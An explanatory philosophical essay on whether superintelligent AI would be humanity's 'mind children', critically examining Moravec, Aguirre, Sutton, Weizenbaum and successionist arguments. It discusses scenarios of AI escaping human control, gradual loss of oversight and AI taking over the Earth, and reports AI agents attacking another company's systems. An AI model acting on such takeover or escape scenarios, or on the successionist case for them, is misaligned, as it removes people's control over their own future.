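# Superintelligence as humanity's offspring and achievement: the mind-children view and its critics

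## What is the mind-children reply, and which objection does it answer?

The mind-children view is that machines more intelligent than people would be humanity's descendants, and that a future they controlled would still be a human achievement. The name comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in the 1980s called intelligent machines "the children of our minds" (quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*). They would descend from people through culture instead of genes. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Daniel Faggella defend versions of the view today. Their opponents think humans should never build minds greater than their own, or at least not for a long time, because the future would then no longer belong to humans.

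Such a mind is usually called a superintelligence, meaning an artificial mind that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" and remarked that the first one would be the last invention humans ever needed to build. His remark sounds cheerful given what the machine might go on to invent, but it also implies that human inventors would have nothing left to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in 2014 under the newer word. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that he included scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom among the areas in which a superintelligence would surpass humans.

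### The humanist objection

Much of the worry about superintelligence is about harm, such as war, mass unemployment, or a machine that kills everyone. The humanist objection applies even if none of this happens. Suppose engineers solve the alignment problem, which is getting an advanced AI system to reliably do what humans want, and the resulting machine is generous, so that people live long and comfortable lives under it. The objection's proponents still think something has gone badly wrong, because humans have stopped making their own future.

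A recent statement comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Most of the essay is about harm, but one of its arguments does not depend on harm. It begins with delegation that nobody would regret at the time. A chief executive whose rivals use AI advisers has to use one too. The adviser works many times faster than any person, by methods the executive cannot follow, and its advice keeps turning out to be good. Eventually the executive's job is just to click "yes, go ahead". If the same thing happens in companies, armies and governments, people find one day that they are not in charge of very much, although no machine has rebelled.

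The gap becomes far wider with superintelligence. Aguirre compares a person in command of one to a fern in command of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, "control" would be the wrong word. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. Roughly, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways of varying.

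Aguirre writes only that this argument "approaches" a mathematical fact. The formal results are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics, and he allows that a future system, built by quite different methods, could have provable safety properties. The comparison also somewhat underrates humans, since a fern has no wishes to state and cannot notice when the company ignores it. But a version in Aguirre's footnote is harder to answer. The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it, the first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. General Motors will then look after the fern only as much as its executives and shareholders happen to care about ferns, and the instructions will have almost no effect. Even if they care a great deal and the fern does very well, it still makes none of the decisions.

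That version of the objection applies even if the optimist is right about outcomes. Aguirre writes that in the good case "we would be spoiled, but spoiled children", which reverses Moravec's picture of humans as the parents. The objection combines a factual claim, that humans could not keep real control of a superintelligence, with an evaluative claim, that losing control is bad even if life goes well. Aguirre argues for the factual claim and largely assumes the evaluative one.

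He may be right to expect agreement. In *Building an unpopular world*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% took a negative view of an AI-run future, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. A smaller share, 45%, wanted no superintelligent agents to exist. The gap suggests that many people object more to superintelligent AI making the decisions than to its existence. These are quick answers about a world nobody has seen, so they are decent evidence that the objection is common but no evidence that it is sound.

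Some people who raise this objection think humans should never make their superiors, however safe the method and however wide the consent. Aguirre thinks only that humans should not do so yet. He wants governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI, and his worked example sets the limits at 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running it. He would let an international agency raise the cap if provable safety guarantees became available. He writes that humanity might eventually choose to build systems that are less like tools and more like wise benefactors, provided that it first has the science and institutions to do so safely and that humanity as a whole makes the choice.

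The mind-children reply answers the objection that superintelligence should never be built, but has much less force against the objection that it should not be built yet. A couple who believe that having children would be the best thing they ever do can still wait until they have somewhere to live, and someone who agreed with Moravec entirely could also accept Aguirre's caps. There is some tension within the "not yet" position, though. If Aguirre is right about the fern, the decision to go ahead would be close to the last large decision humans ever made, and he calls it irreversible. Someone who could approve of that decision under good conditions does not think humans must keep control forever, only that they have the right to be the ones who give it up.

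### The reply in five premises

Written out in steps, the mind-children reply looks like this:

1. Superintelligent minds of human making would be humanity's descendants.
2. Making them would be humanity's achievement, perhaps its greatest.
3. What they went on to do would therefore remain humanly authored.
4. They would be at least as valuable as humans are.
5. So their taking over would be no loss that anyone ought to forbid.

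A person can hold almost any of these claims without the others, and prominent people do. The "therefore" and the "so" make it look as if anyone who accepts the first claim has to accept the last.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sees AI as humanity's descendant but does not want it to replace people. In a 2017 blog post, quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote that humans will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". He thought humanity would either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade into a side branch of the evolutionary tree, or find a way to merge with the machines. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further role. Altman hoped for the merger, and he has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

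Elon Musk used the same image in October 2026 but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He posted that carrying superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Émile P. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as an endorsement of humanity's replacement. Taken literally, the post goes only as far as the second premise, that spreading superintelligence would count as a success for the species that started it. Musk doesn't say what would happen to humanity afterwards, although the metaphor suggests it would no longer be needed.

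Being humanity's descendant is also different from being its achievement. A cathedral is an achievement but not a descendant, while a mind that emerged by accident from a badly supervised experiment might be a descendant, in the sense that it grew out of human work, without being an achievement.

Neither of them guarantees value. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. In Scott Alexander's version, from *Should The Future Be Human?*, it kills all humans and turns the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, makes no art, and does no science except to improve its paperclip technology. It erases every record of human history to use the atoms. Building it took humans great skill, and if making the maker is enough for authorship, humans also authored the paperclips. The first three premises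 could therefore all be true of a future with nothing good in it.

Beings also do not need to descend from humans to be valuable. Wise and happy beings from another star might be just as valuable as humans, even though no human helped create them.

The fourth premise also doesn't lead directly to the fifth. A person's neighbours are at least as valuable as that person, but it doesn't follow that they may take that person's house. Getting from equal or greater value to a permitted takeover requires another premise, such as that the total amount of value in the world is what matters, regardless of who has it. Some defenders of the reply believe this, but it is a substantial ethical claim, and people impressed by the talk of children may not notice that they have agreed to it.

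One can also welcome humanity's replacement by AI without thinking of AI as our offspring. The English philosopher Nick Land is known for the line "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) describes his position as the view that capitalism perfects itself and leads by its own dynamics to superintelligent AI, without being driven by human values. On this view nobody directs the future, and Land offers no comfort to people who hoped to direct it.

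Only the last two premises bear on replacement. Ordinary parents have descendants, may think of them as the best thing they have done, and may see them carry on the family's work, but none of this is a reason for the parents to leave the world early. The first three premises address the complaint that the future would not be *ours*. It could be ours because we made the beings who shape it, or because we still have a say in what happens. Aguirre's fern lacks a say, so premise 3 answers him only if having made those beings is enough to make the future ours.

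### Two kinds of succession, four positions

Successionism is the view that artificial minds should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. Rudolf Laine, who credits the AI researcher Andrew Critch with the word, pointed out in 2026 that it covers two changes. In control succession, artificial minds rather than humans decide the course of the future, whether or not humans survive. In experiential succession, artificial minds replace humans as the beings whose experience gives the world its value.

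Experiential succession raises the question of moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, which is why it is possible to wrong a dog but not a stone. If artificial minds feel nothing, most people would say that nothing would matter any more in a world containing only them, however clever they were. Nobody can yet settle whether they would feel anything. Aguirre notes that there is no reliable theory of consciousness, and that AI systems' reports of their own sentience are probably poor evidence. Control succession doesn't raise this difficulty, because an unconscious system could run a government.

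Some of what people class as successionism is only a forecast, not approval or permission. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a study of why such ideas spread whether or not they are true, treats as successionist the stories in which AI's replacement of humanity is desirable, heroic or inevitable. Sutton, as Truthdig quotes him, maintains both that succession is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it. The second claim does not follow from the first, since doctors rightly treat patients even though every patient will eventually die. The five premises do not include the claim that succession is inevitable, and the reply is better without it.

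In October 2026 Scott Alexander argued that critics of successionism were confusing it with support for handover. True successionists want AIs to take over even if this means killing humans or overriding their interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first, and think that aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests better than human officials do. Alexander rejects successionism and finds the handover view plausible.

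With these distinctions four positions come into view.

| Position | Who decides the course of the future | Whose experience counts | Kind of succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans remain in charge | Humans, with AI as a tool | Humans and animals | None |
| Handover | Aligned AI systems, for the sake of humans | Humans and animals, perhaps AI as well | Control |
| Coexistence with free artificial minds | Artificial minds, alone or together with humans | Humans, animals and artificial minds | Control, in whole or in part |
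| Replacement | Artificial minds | Artificial minds only | Control and experiential |

Aguirre belongs in the first row, at least for now. The fourth row fits Sigal Samuel's definition of AI successionists in Vox, which Torres (2026) quotes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. Under that definition, they regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if that meant human extinction.

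Handover differs from the others because its supporters need none of the five premises. They can think of an AI government as a very good appliance, with no moral status and no kinship with humans. The humanist objection still applies to them in full, since the fern at General Motors is a case of successful handover. How deep the change goes depends on whether people could take control back, and an arrangement that voters can cancel next year is closer to hiring staff than to succession.

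The table has no row for people who become machines themselves. Torres distinguishes AI that displaces humanity, like an invasive species on an island, from "posthumans" who are transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. Altman's merger falls in the second group. Torres regards both as forms of "pro-extinctionism", because the biological species would disappear either way. Whether uploading involves succession at all depends on whether the uploaded mind is still the same person, and comparing AI to children doesn't settle that question of personal identity.

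Torres also doubts that the third row is stable. Some people hope to create superior minds and keep humanity too, which Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres argues that humans in such a world would be useless to the beings who ran it and would consume resources those beings wanted for other purposes, so the beings would have little reason to keep them. This argument holds only if powerful beings preserve only what is useful to them. Humans are the only case we can check, and the evidence is mixed. Humans, as Aguirre observes, have developed ethical systems under which they treat at least some other species well, but they also run factory farms. Coexistence may be possible, but humans would depend on the goodwill of their successors.

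## How did Moravec argue that robots would be humanity's descendants?

The roboticist Hans Moravec spent most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it succeeded three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet, as he told Charles Platt in *Superhumanism* (1995), a Wired profile. The experience convinced him that the computers of the day were about a million times too weak to match a human brain, but that they would catch up.

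Moravec had two arguments for welcoming what came next. In the first, about culture, he concluded that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants. In the second, about personal identity, he concluded that people alive today could become such machines. He usually presented them one after the other, so it is easy to mistake them for a single argument.

### The argument from culture

Moravec's *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) outlines the argument from culture and predicts that "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny will inherit the universe". He developed the argument at length in *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from the book, summarizes it. A human being grows from a DNA tape holding about a billion bits of information, which evolution took three billion years of trial and error to accumulate. Late in that process, some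 animals evolved nervous systems that could learn. Learning is a faster kind of evolution, because an animal can try something new without first growing a new body. Once animals could pass on what they had learned, by example and later through language, they had a second inheritance alongside the genetic one. Printing and computers have been speeding up this cultural inheritance.

People now depend on a huge stock of information that is not in their genes. This culture still needs people to read its books and repair its machines. Moravec expected machines to take over these jobs until they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Our DNA would then be "out of a job", because culture would no longer need human biology.

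The argument has three steps:

1. Culture has overtaken genes as the main carrier of what people hand on.
2. Machines will be able to carry all of that culture, and extend it, without human help.
3. So humanity's line will continue in them.

The first step has some recent support. Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution* reports on a paper by Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood, who argue that culture now leads genetics in shaping human evolution because practices spread faster than genes can. Their claim is about speed, though, and about culture in humans, who still inherit genes. Genes that hardly change between generations still build the brain that learns the culture, so their contribution can be very large even though it changes slowly.

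The second step conflates being able to carry a culture with living by it. In 1978 Moravec was sure that a machine civilisation would take along everything people consider important, including the information in their minds and genes, so that it could rebuild a human community if the occasion arose. He was describing an archive, and a museum that owned every surviving Etruscan pot would not be continuing Etruscan civilisation. To be heirs in the sense that step 3 requires, the machines would have to keep using what they inherited.

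In *Robot* (1999), Moravec describes robots as machines that will "learn our skills, and share our goals and values". But his account of their later history in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) gives reasons for doubt. It describes machines far out in space that redesign themselves as they please. The laws that humans built into them matter less and less, since there are no human voters nearby. Each machine keeps a set of basic principles that it rarely alters, but even those evolve by natural selection. Moravec expects decency to survive because a reputation for it benefits beings who live forever and remember everyone they have dealt with. He may be right, but this would make any long-lived trader decent, whoever had built it, so human values would survive only where they were useful.

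Moravec called the process a "genetic takeover", and used the phrase in the title of a 1989 chapter, *Human Culture*. *Memetic Takeover*, a web essay on the idea, traces the phrase to a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith, who proposed that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to evolve and that organic molecules later took over from them. Few people would call humans the children of clay. In this kind of takeover, the new carrier of hereditary information does the old one's work but need not keep any of the information the old one carried.

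### Retirement and wildlife

Moravec concluded that people should make way for the machines because they are our descendants. In the synopsis of *Robot* in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he calls them "ourselves in more potent form" and says people ought to give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". This conclusion doesn't follow, even if the argument from culture shows that the machines are our descendants.

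His other reasons concern competition and survival. If the United States stopped developing technology, he wrote in 1978, it would soon fall to the Soviet military or to its trading partners. If the whole human race stopped, he argued, a virus, an asteroid or a dying sun would eventually destroy it, and only a large, fast-growing culture has a chance of lasting. These are reasons to build capable machines and spread into space, but they don't show that humans should disappear afterward.

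Moravec planned for humans to have a pleasant interval of retirement. "I really see no alternative but retirement," he told Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. In his 1994 scheme, robots do all the essential work, only humans vote, and taxes on automated companies pay for a pension that eventually starts at birth. The companies have laws built into their characters, which they want to obey, and they jointly suppress any company that breaks them. Anyone who wants to become a machine of unlimited power must give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with a severance payment.

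Companies then move their research into space, where taxes are low and dangerous experiments harm nobody. When one parent company goes bankrupt, its division in the asteroid belt carries on unsupervised, and humans lose control of it. "The result is self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife," Moravec told Platt. It competes, spreads and eventually wants the Earth's material too. He thought humanity would not last long after that, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

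The family comparison fits this story badly, because parents don't normally talk about their children the way Moravec talked about robots. He had "few qualms" about keeping even very superior thinking machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because a robot can be built to enjoy it. Those machines are also not the ones that inherit. The heirs are machines that escaped human control, and nobody decides to leave them anything. The synopsis of *Robot* divides superintelligences into "tame" ones, which look after people for a while, and "wild" ones, to whom the future belongs.

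### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Moravec did not find the success of his mind children entirely consoling. In *After Life* he admits that it would be disappointing to live for eons only to be upstaged by "our artificial progeny" as they explained their discoveries to us in baby talk. He writes that robots "leave our question unanswered", meaning the question of whether you and I can personally take part. He made his second argument to address this question, which would not arise if our descendants' triumph were already our own.

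The argument rests on a thought experiment. You lie in an operating theatre, fully conscious, with your skull open. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of your brain and writes a program that models it. You and the surgeon compare the program's signals with those of the living tissue and correct the program until they match. You then get a button that replaces the tissue's output with the program's while you press it, and you should notice no difference. Once you are satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the dead layer and moves down to the next. In the end your skull is empty and your mind is running on the computer beside you. Your old body dies, and the surgeon connects the computer to a new one. In earlier versions, the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons.

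The argument is that no single replacement could have ended your mind, since each new part does exactly what the old part did, so you must still be there at the end. According to Platt, Moravec had already put a version of this argument to another student in high school, asking at what point the humanness would disappear.

The button test can show that the patient's behaviour stays the same, but not that their experience does. The patient would report any change through the same brain that the surgeon is replacing, and each replacement part behaves exactly like the original, so the patient will say that nothing has changed whether or not anything has. Moravec's attitude was that if a robot claims to be conscious and seems to be conscious, nobody can prove that it isn't. This is a fair reply to someone who is certain that machines can't be conscious, but it gives less reassurance to a patient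 who wants to know whether they will still be conscious after the operation.

He gave the theory behind it in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, which contrasts body identity, the view that a person is a particular piece of living matter, with pattern identity, the view he prefers. Under pattern identity, a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", and the rest is "mere jelly". He tests the two views by imagining a machine that scans a traveller, takes the body apart and builds a duplicate somewhere else. The machine kills the traveller if body identity is right, but only transports them if pattern identity is right. Under pattern identity, if two receivers pick up the signal, both arrivals are the traveller. Destroying one of them immediately would lose nothing, but destroying one after a year would be murder, because by then their separate lives would have made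 them different people.

If pattern identity is true, the slow surgery is unnecessary, as Moravec acknowledges when he offers a single quick scan to the squeamish. But someone might accept the surgery and refuse the scan because only the surgery keeps the process going without interruption. The thought experiment therefore gives less support to pattern identity than Moravec needed. John McCarthy, who had founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a student, read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press. In his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication, complained that the book did not sufficiently acknowledge its wishful thinking, and suggested that Moravec elaborate the chapter called "What am I?".

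Even if the argument works, it applies only to machines that used to be people. Under pattern identity, you survive wherever your pattern continues, so a machine can be a surviving person only if it continues the pattern of someone who existed earlier. A robot that engineers build from scratch doesn't continue anyone's pattern, even if it knows everything humans have written.

Moravec might answer that humanity is a cultural pattern and that the robots continue it. But he sets a high standard for individuals, whose copies must match the original so closely that the patient can't feel the switch. The robots in *Mind Children* act and think as humans do, "however inhuman" they may be in physical or mental detail. They don't match humans that closely, so by the standard he applies to individuals they are something new.

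His uploaded humans also eventually have trouble meeting that standard. They speed up their thinking a thousandfold, remove most of their capacity for boredom, enlarge their memories and trade recollections with other people. Moravec expects that in the long run most of their memories will be of things that happened to someone else. Ordinary people also change a great deal between eight and eighty, but not by exchanging memories. Yet Moravec also compares a person to a message, and says that a significant change makes it a different message. By his own test, the person who was uploaded would eventually be gone. He more or less accepts this, writing that identity will lose its present meaning.

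### Succession or transformation?

Moravec wrote in 1994 that by about the middle of this century, humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or "transformed itself into something quite new", depending on your point of view. But which description is right also depends partly on what happens. The machines would be successors if engineers built them from nothing while the last humans died in comfort, whereas humanity would have transformed itself if everyone had the operation and survived it.

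Whether Moravec's scenario describes humanity's transformation, its succession or its end depends on what "humanity" means. If it means the biological species, humanity ends whether or not people upload their minds. If it means the people themselves, they are transformed when they upload, provided pattern identity is true, and succeeded by others when they don't. If it means a culture or a lineage, both cases can count as transformation. Moravec moves between the second and third meanings, which is easy to do because his scenario includes both former humans and former company divisions. They meet in space and exchange design tips, which blurs their different origins even as the population as a whole grows more varied. But a person who stayed behind on Earth and died would have had no part in this.

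The same question arises from Moravec's exchange with Platt, who had remarked that the machines would bring about "our demise". Moravec replied that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. But a generation can die without its kind going extinct because its children belong to the same kind and can have children of their own. In Moravec's future, there are eventually no more human children. His comparison therefore works only if robots already count as members of the kind that survives, which is what he was trying to show. Robin Hanson tries to establish this with a Darwinian definition of a descendant.

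Unlike most children, the machines in Moravec's account also cause their parents' deaths, by taking the planet. *Mind Children* states this more bluntly than the interview, describing a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

Moravec added that the robots were much more likely than our biological children to resurrect us. He imagined them reconstructing past people in simulation by tracing the movements of atoms backwards. Here he returned to the argument from identity, and it no longer matters that the robots are our children, because any sufficiently powerful and curious being could run the simulation.

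Moravec told Platt that progress, like evolution, is "inflicted on people," but also that people would have a choice. They could decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and later to one that loves them. People would make each purchase voluntarily without ever getting to choose the combined result.

### How the forecasts have done

Moravec's predictions have a mixed record. In 1978 he expected truly smart machines by 2010. In 1988 he predicted human-like performance on a $10,000 personal computer around 2028, and ten years later he predicted it on a $1,000 one in the late 2030s, according to his 1998 preface to *Robot*. He was too cautious about computing power. He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of ten trillion instructions per second and expected supercomputers to reach that around 2010, but the fastest machines were performing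 calculations at that rate several years earlier. He was mostly too optimistic about robots. Robot vacuum cleaners reached homes before his date of 2005, but the "universal" robots he expected around 2010, able to repair cars and clean bathrooms, did not arrive. He was also wrong that the fastest progress would come from robotics. He compared the learning of the neural networks of his day to that of slugs, but the systems that now write software and do advanced mathematics are neural networks, trained largely on human text and mostly without bodies. If anything, this supports the argument from culture, since such machines learn directly from the cultural record. His date for robots that outdo people at every job, 2040, is still to come.

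### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought the forecasts were beside the point. He had become famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and had fled Nazi Germany as a boy in 1936. In February 1990 he gave a lecture in Austria on *Mind Children*, titled *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("Artificial intelligence as the final solution to the human question"). He did not believe Moravec's programme was technically possible, but in the printed lecture he complains that he had read some 25 reviews of the book and all of them asked only whether it could be done. He wanted to know why intelligent and likeable people proposed it, why society paid for it, and why almost nobody protested. He feared the idea itself and thought it was already doing harm. If people believe that humanity will vanish anyway and that little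 of value will go with it, a nuclear war may begin to seem less terrible.

Weizenbaum explained the Nazi comparison some years later to Bernhard Pörksen, who published their conversation as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. The Nazis had described Jews as vermin, which made it easier to kill them. Weizenbaum thought that calling people mere information-processing machines would similarly reduce respect for them and make their possible end "seemingly bearable". He was not accusing Moravec of Nazi sympathies. He objected to the claim that people are nothing more than information processors, though he accepted that scientists could treat them that way for a particular purpose.

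This charge is unfair to Moravec personally. The Nazis marked some people as worthless in order to murder them, while Moravec's description applies to everyone, himself included, and his plan gives everyone a pension. A person can also believe that minds are patterns of information and still consider them precious. *Dualism Through Reductionism* treats killing a copy that has lived for a year as murder. But Weizenbaum was right that the book makes humanity's end easier to bear, since that is a large part of its purpose. In the passages he translates, people disappear quietly like aged parents and very little is lost. Platt, who had seen material from Moravec's next book, quotes its reference to "Earth's small-minded biological natives".

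Moravec writes that we can be proud when the machines call themselves our successors. In his lecture, Weizenbaum also raises the smaller objection that we won't be there to be proud.

Platt's profile reports that Weizenbaum considered the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Moravec says in the profile that the robots would be a continuation of us, but he is responding to Platt's word "demise". This doesn't answer Weizenbaum's objection, which was about how people would treat one another in the meantime. *After Life* suggests another answer, since Moravec says there that only "human chauvinists" would see an advantage in staying biological. That accusation against people like Weizenbaum needs its own argument.

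### Minsky and de Garis

Weizenbaum had been hearing such ideas since about 1970. He recalled an MIT seminar with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, in which someone asked where people's loyalty should lie if humans came into conflict with intelligence in the universe. Weizenbaum was the only one to vote for humans. He also quoted Minsky as saying that if we are lucky, the robots will keep us as pets.

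In "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", published in Scientific American in 1994, Minsky answers, "Yes, but they will be our children." He relies mostly on Moravec's second argument, that people who want to live longer and think better will replace worn-out parts of their bodies and then parts of their brains, until little of the original is left. The robots who inherit the Earth would then be the same people, rebuilt, so "children" is an odd word for them. Minsky ends by arguing that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and should see that their efforts don't go to waste. But those creatures were trying to eat and raise their young, and it is hard to see how a debt to them commits anyone to building robots.

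Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist who worked on hardware for artificial brains in the 1990s, expected far more resistance than Moravec did. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that the debate over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects, would dominate this century's politics. He called those who wanted to build them Cosmists and those who would stop them Terrans. The Terrans would see the machines as a threat to their families' lives and strike before it was too late. De Garis thought the war, fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, could kill billions. He counted himself a Cosmist, with misgivings, and did not promise that the artilects would treat people kindly if his side won.

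## What do Sutton and other successionists argue now?

De Garis expected people to fight over whether to build their successors. Richard Sutton thinks they will get successors in any case. Sutton, who teaches at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. His argument has none of Moravec's dates or asteroid colonies. He gave it in four steps to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*:

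1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Patel agreed with all four steps and with the conclusion.

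The conclusion includes the words "or augmented humans", so a world run by people with computers in their heads would fit it as well as a world run by machines. It is also only about control succession, since nothing in the four steps implies that humans die out.

### Do the four steps hold?

The first step describes politics accurately, and even opponents of succession accept it. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, writes in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that "there is no 'we' who decides what to do". But people can stop a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Governments that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although biologists cloned a sheep in 1996. Those cases were easier, since manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals and few people want a clone.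 Superintelligence would be worth far more to whoever had it. For now, though, only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems, so an agreement among a few of them would do much to prevent superintelligence from being built.

Some of these companies have shown that they can stop briefly. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are limited evidence against the idea that competition makes holding back impossible, because they were short and each company chose to pause in response to a safety problem. Preventing superintelligence would require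 every capable developer to hold back for as long as the technology remained possible to build.

Sutton would not welcome an authority that could make them do so. In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, he recommends "decentralized cooperation" and opposes centralised control based on fear. So the first step describes a situation he also recommends, and people who took his advice would help make his forecast come true.

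The second step is likely, given enough time. But "eventually" could mean ten years or five hundred, and the difference matters to Aguirre, who wants humanity to wait. Succession also doesn't depend on that step, since people can build things they don't understand. Farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

The third step is plausible as a claim about what is possible, because there is no obvious reason why intelligence should stop at the human level. Patel points out elsewhere in the interview that the program AlphaGo could beat any human player of the board game Go, and that its successor AlphaZero could beat AlphaGo every time. But whether anyone builds the general equivalent depends partly on what people decide, which takes the argument back to the first step. Sutton discussed this point on a panel in Toronto in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is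 the future of AI alignment?*, the panel broadly agreed that technological progress can look inevitable but that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter. That fits poorly with Sutton's remark to Patel that the four steps "seem clear and sure to happen".

The plausibility of the fourth step depends on what intelligence means. Sutton likes John McCarthy's definition, in which intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Resources help with almost any goal, so on this definition more intelligent things should generally be better at getting them. But that ability also depends on money, allies, legal rights and physical strength, and the most intelligent people in a country seldom run it. The step looks stronger when one compares species. Ball observes that no other animal seriously competes with humans for control of resources,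 and the gap between a superintelligence and a person might be more like the gap between humans and other animals than like the differences in intelligence among people.

Ball also describes how power could change hands without a struggle, much as it does in Aguirre's story of the chief executive. In Ball's version, AI systems run a whole company so well that human managers would only slow it down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If the same happens across the economy, the market may come to serve machines at least as much as people. A law could require that human managers keep the final say. But unless other countries passed the same law, companies bound by it would lose business to foreign competitors, so this argument also depends on how well people can coordinate.

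On the Toronto panel, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to the fear that smarter beings will exterminate less smart ones, saying there were "virtually zero instances" of this in the historical record. But hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow within about thirty years of its discovery by Europeans. The fourth step doesn't predict extermination anyway. Chimpanzees still exist, but humans decide whether they keep their forests. Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and added that he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. It is unclear how anyone could avoid dominance if the most intelligent things inevitably gain power.

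"Inevitable" is too strong a word for this. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the conclusion about a 66% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Sutton has made a reasonable forecast of what will happen if people don't organise to prevent it.

Sutton also argues that humans have less control to lose than they think. Faggella's interview with him, also called *Richard Sutton*, is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs, and that even citizens often feel they don't control their own governments. Ball has a good answer, which is that no group of humans controls the world from above, but humans collectively are still the ones whose actions shape it. A single voter has almost no influence on an election, but disenfranchising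 all the voters would be a serious loss.

### The four stages of the universe

After arguing that succession will happen, Sutton gives two reasons to feel good about it. The first is that building an intelligent machine would show that people had succeeded in understanding their own minds, which they have tried to do for thousands of years. The second requires taking what he calls the point of view of the universe instead of the human one.

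From there he sees four great stages. Dust became stars, stars made planets, some planets gave rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed things. He regards the last transition as a change from replication to design. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing anything about intelligence. Designers, in his view, understand what they make, so they can change it in more ways and at different speeds. Eventually designed minds would design other minds, and perhaps nothing important would still reproduce by copying.

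Today's AI systems don't fit this description well. Engineers write the procedure by which a neural network learns, but they can't tell in any detail what it has learned or why it works. In this respect they are more like parents than architects. Sutton might reply that he means future AI, since he thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are a dead end. But future AI could also turn out to be good at copying itself. Earlier in the same interview, Sutton discusses whether an AI with spare computing power should copy itself, send the copies to learn about Indonesia or a new game, and then absorb what they learn.

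He thinks the AI should be careful about this, because what it takes in might contain viruses or hidden goals, and "it could be your destruction rather than your increment in knowledge". Humanists have a similar worry about superintelligence. If an artificial mind can reasonably refuse something that would make it more capable but might take it over, it is hard to see why humans should be less cautious.

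A more basic problem with drawing encouragement from Sutton's stages is that, in his story, the later ones don't replace the earlier ones. Stars and planets still exist now that there is life. If the pattern continues, designed minds will exist alongside living things, which is not succession. If it doesn't continue, we can infer little about the fourth stage from the first three. Either way, the order in which things appeared doesn't show that the latest is the best.

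### Can people simply choose to be proud?

Sutton then asked whether to count such machines as part of humanity. "It's our choice," he told Patel. People can call them offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they are "not us" and be horrified. This puzzled him, because people feel so strongly about the answer that it doesn't seem like a choice.

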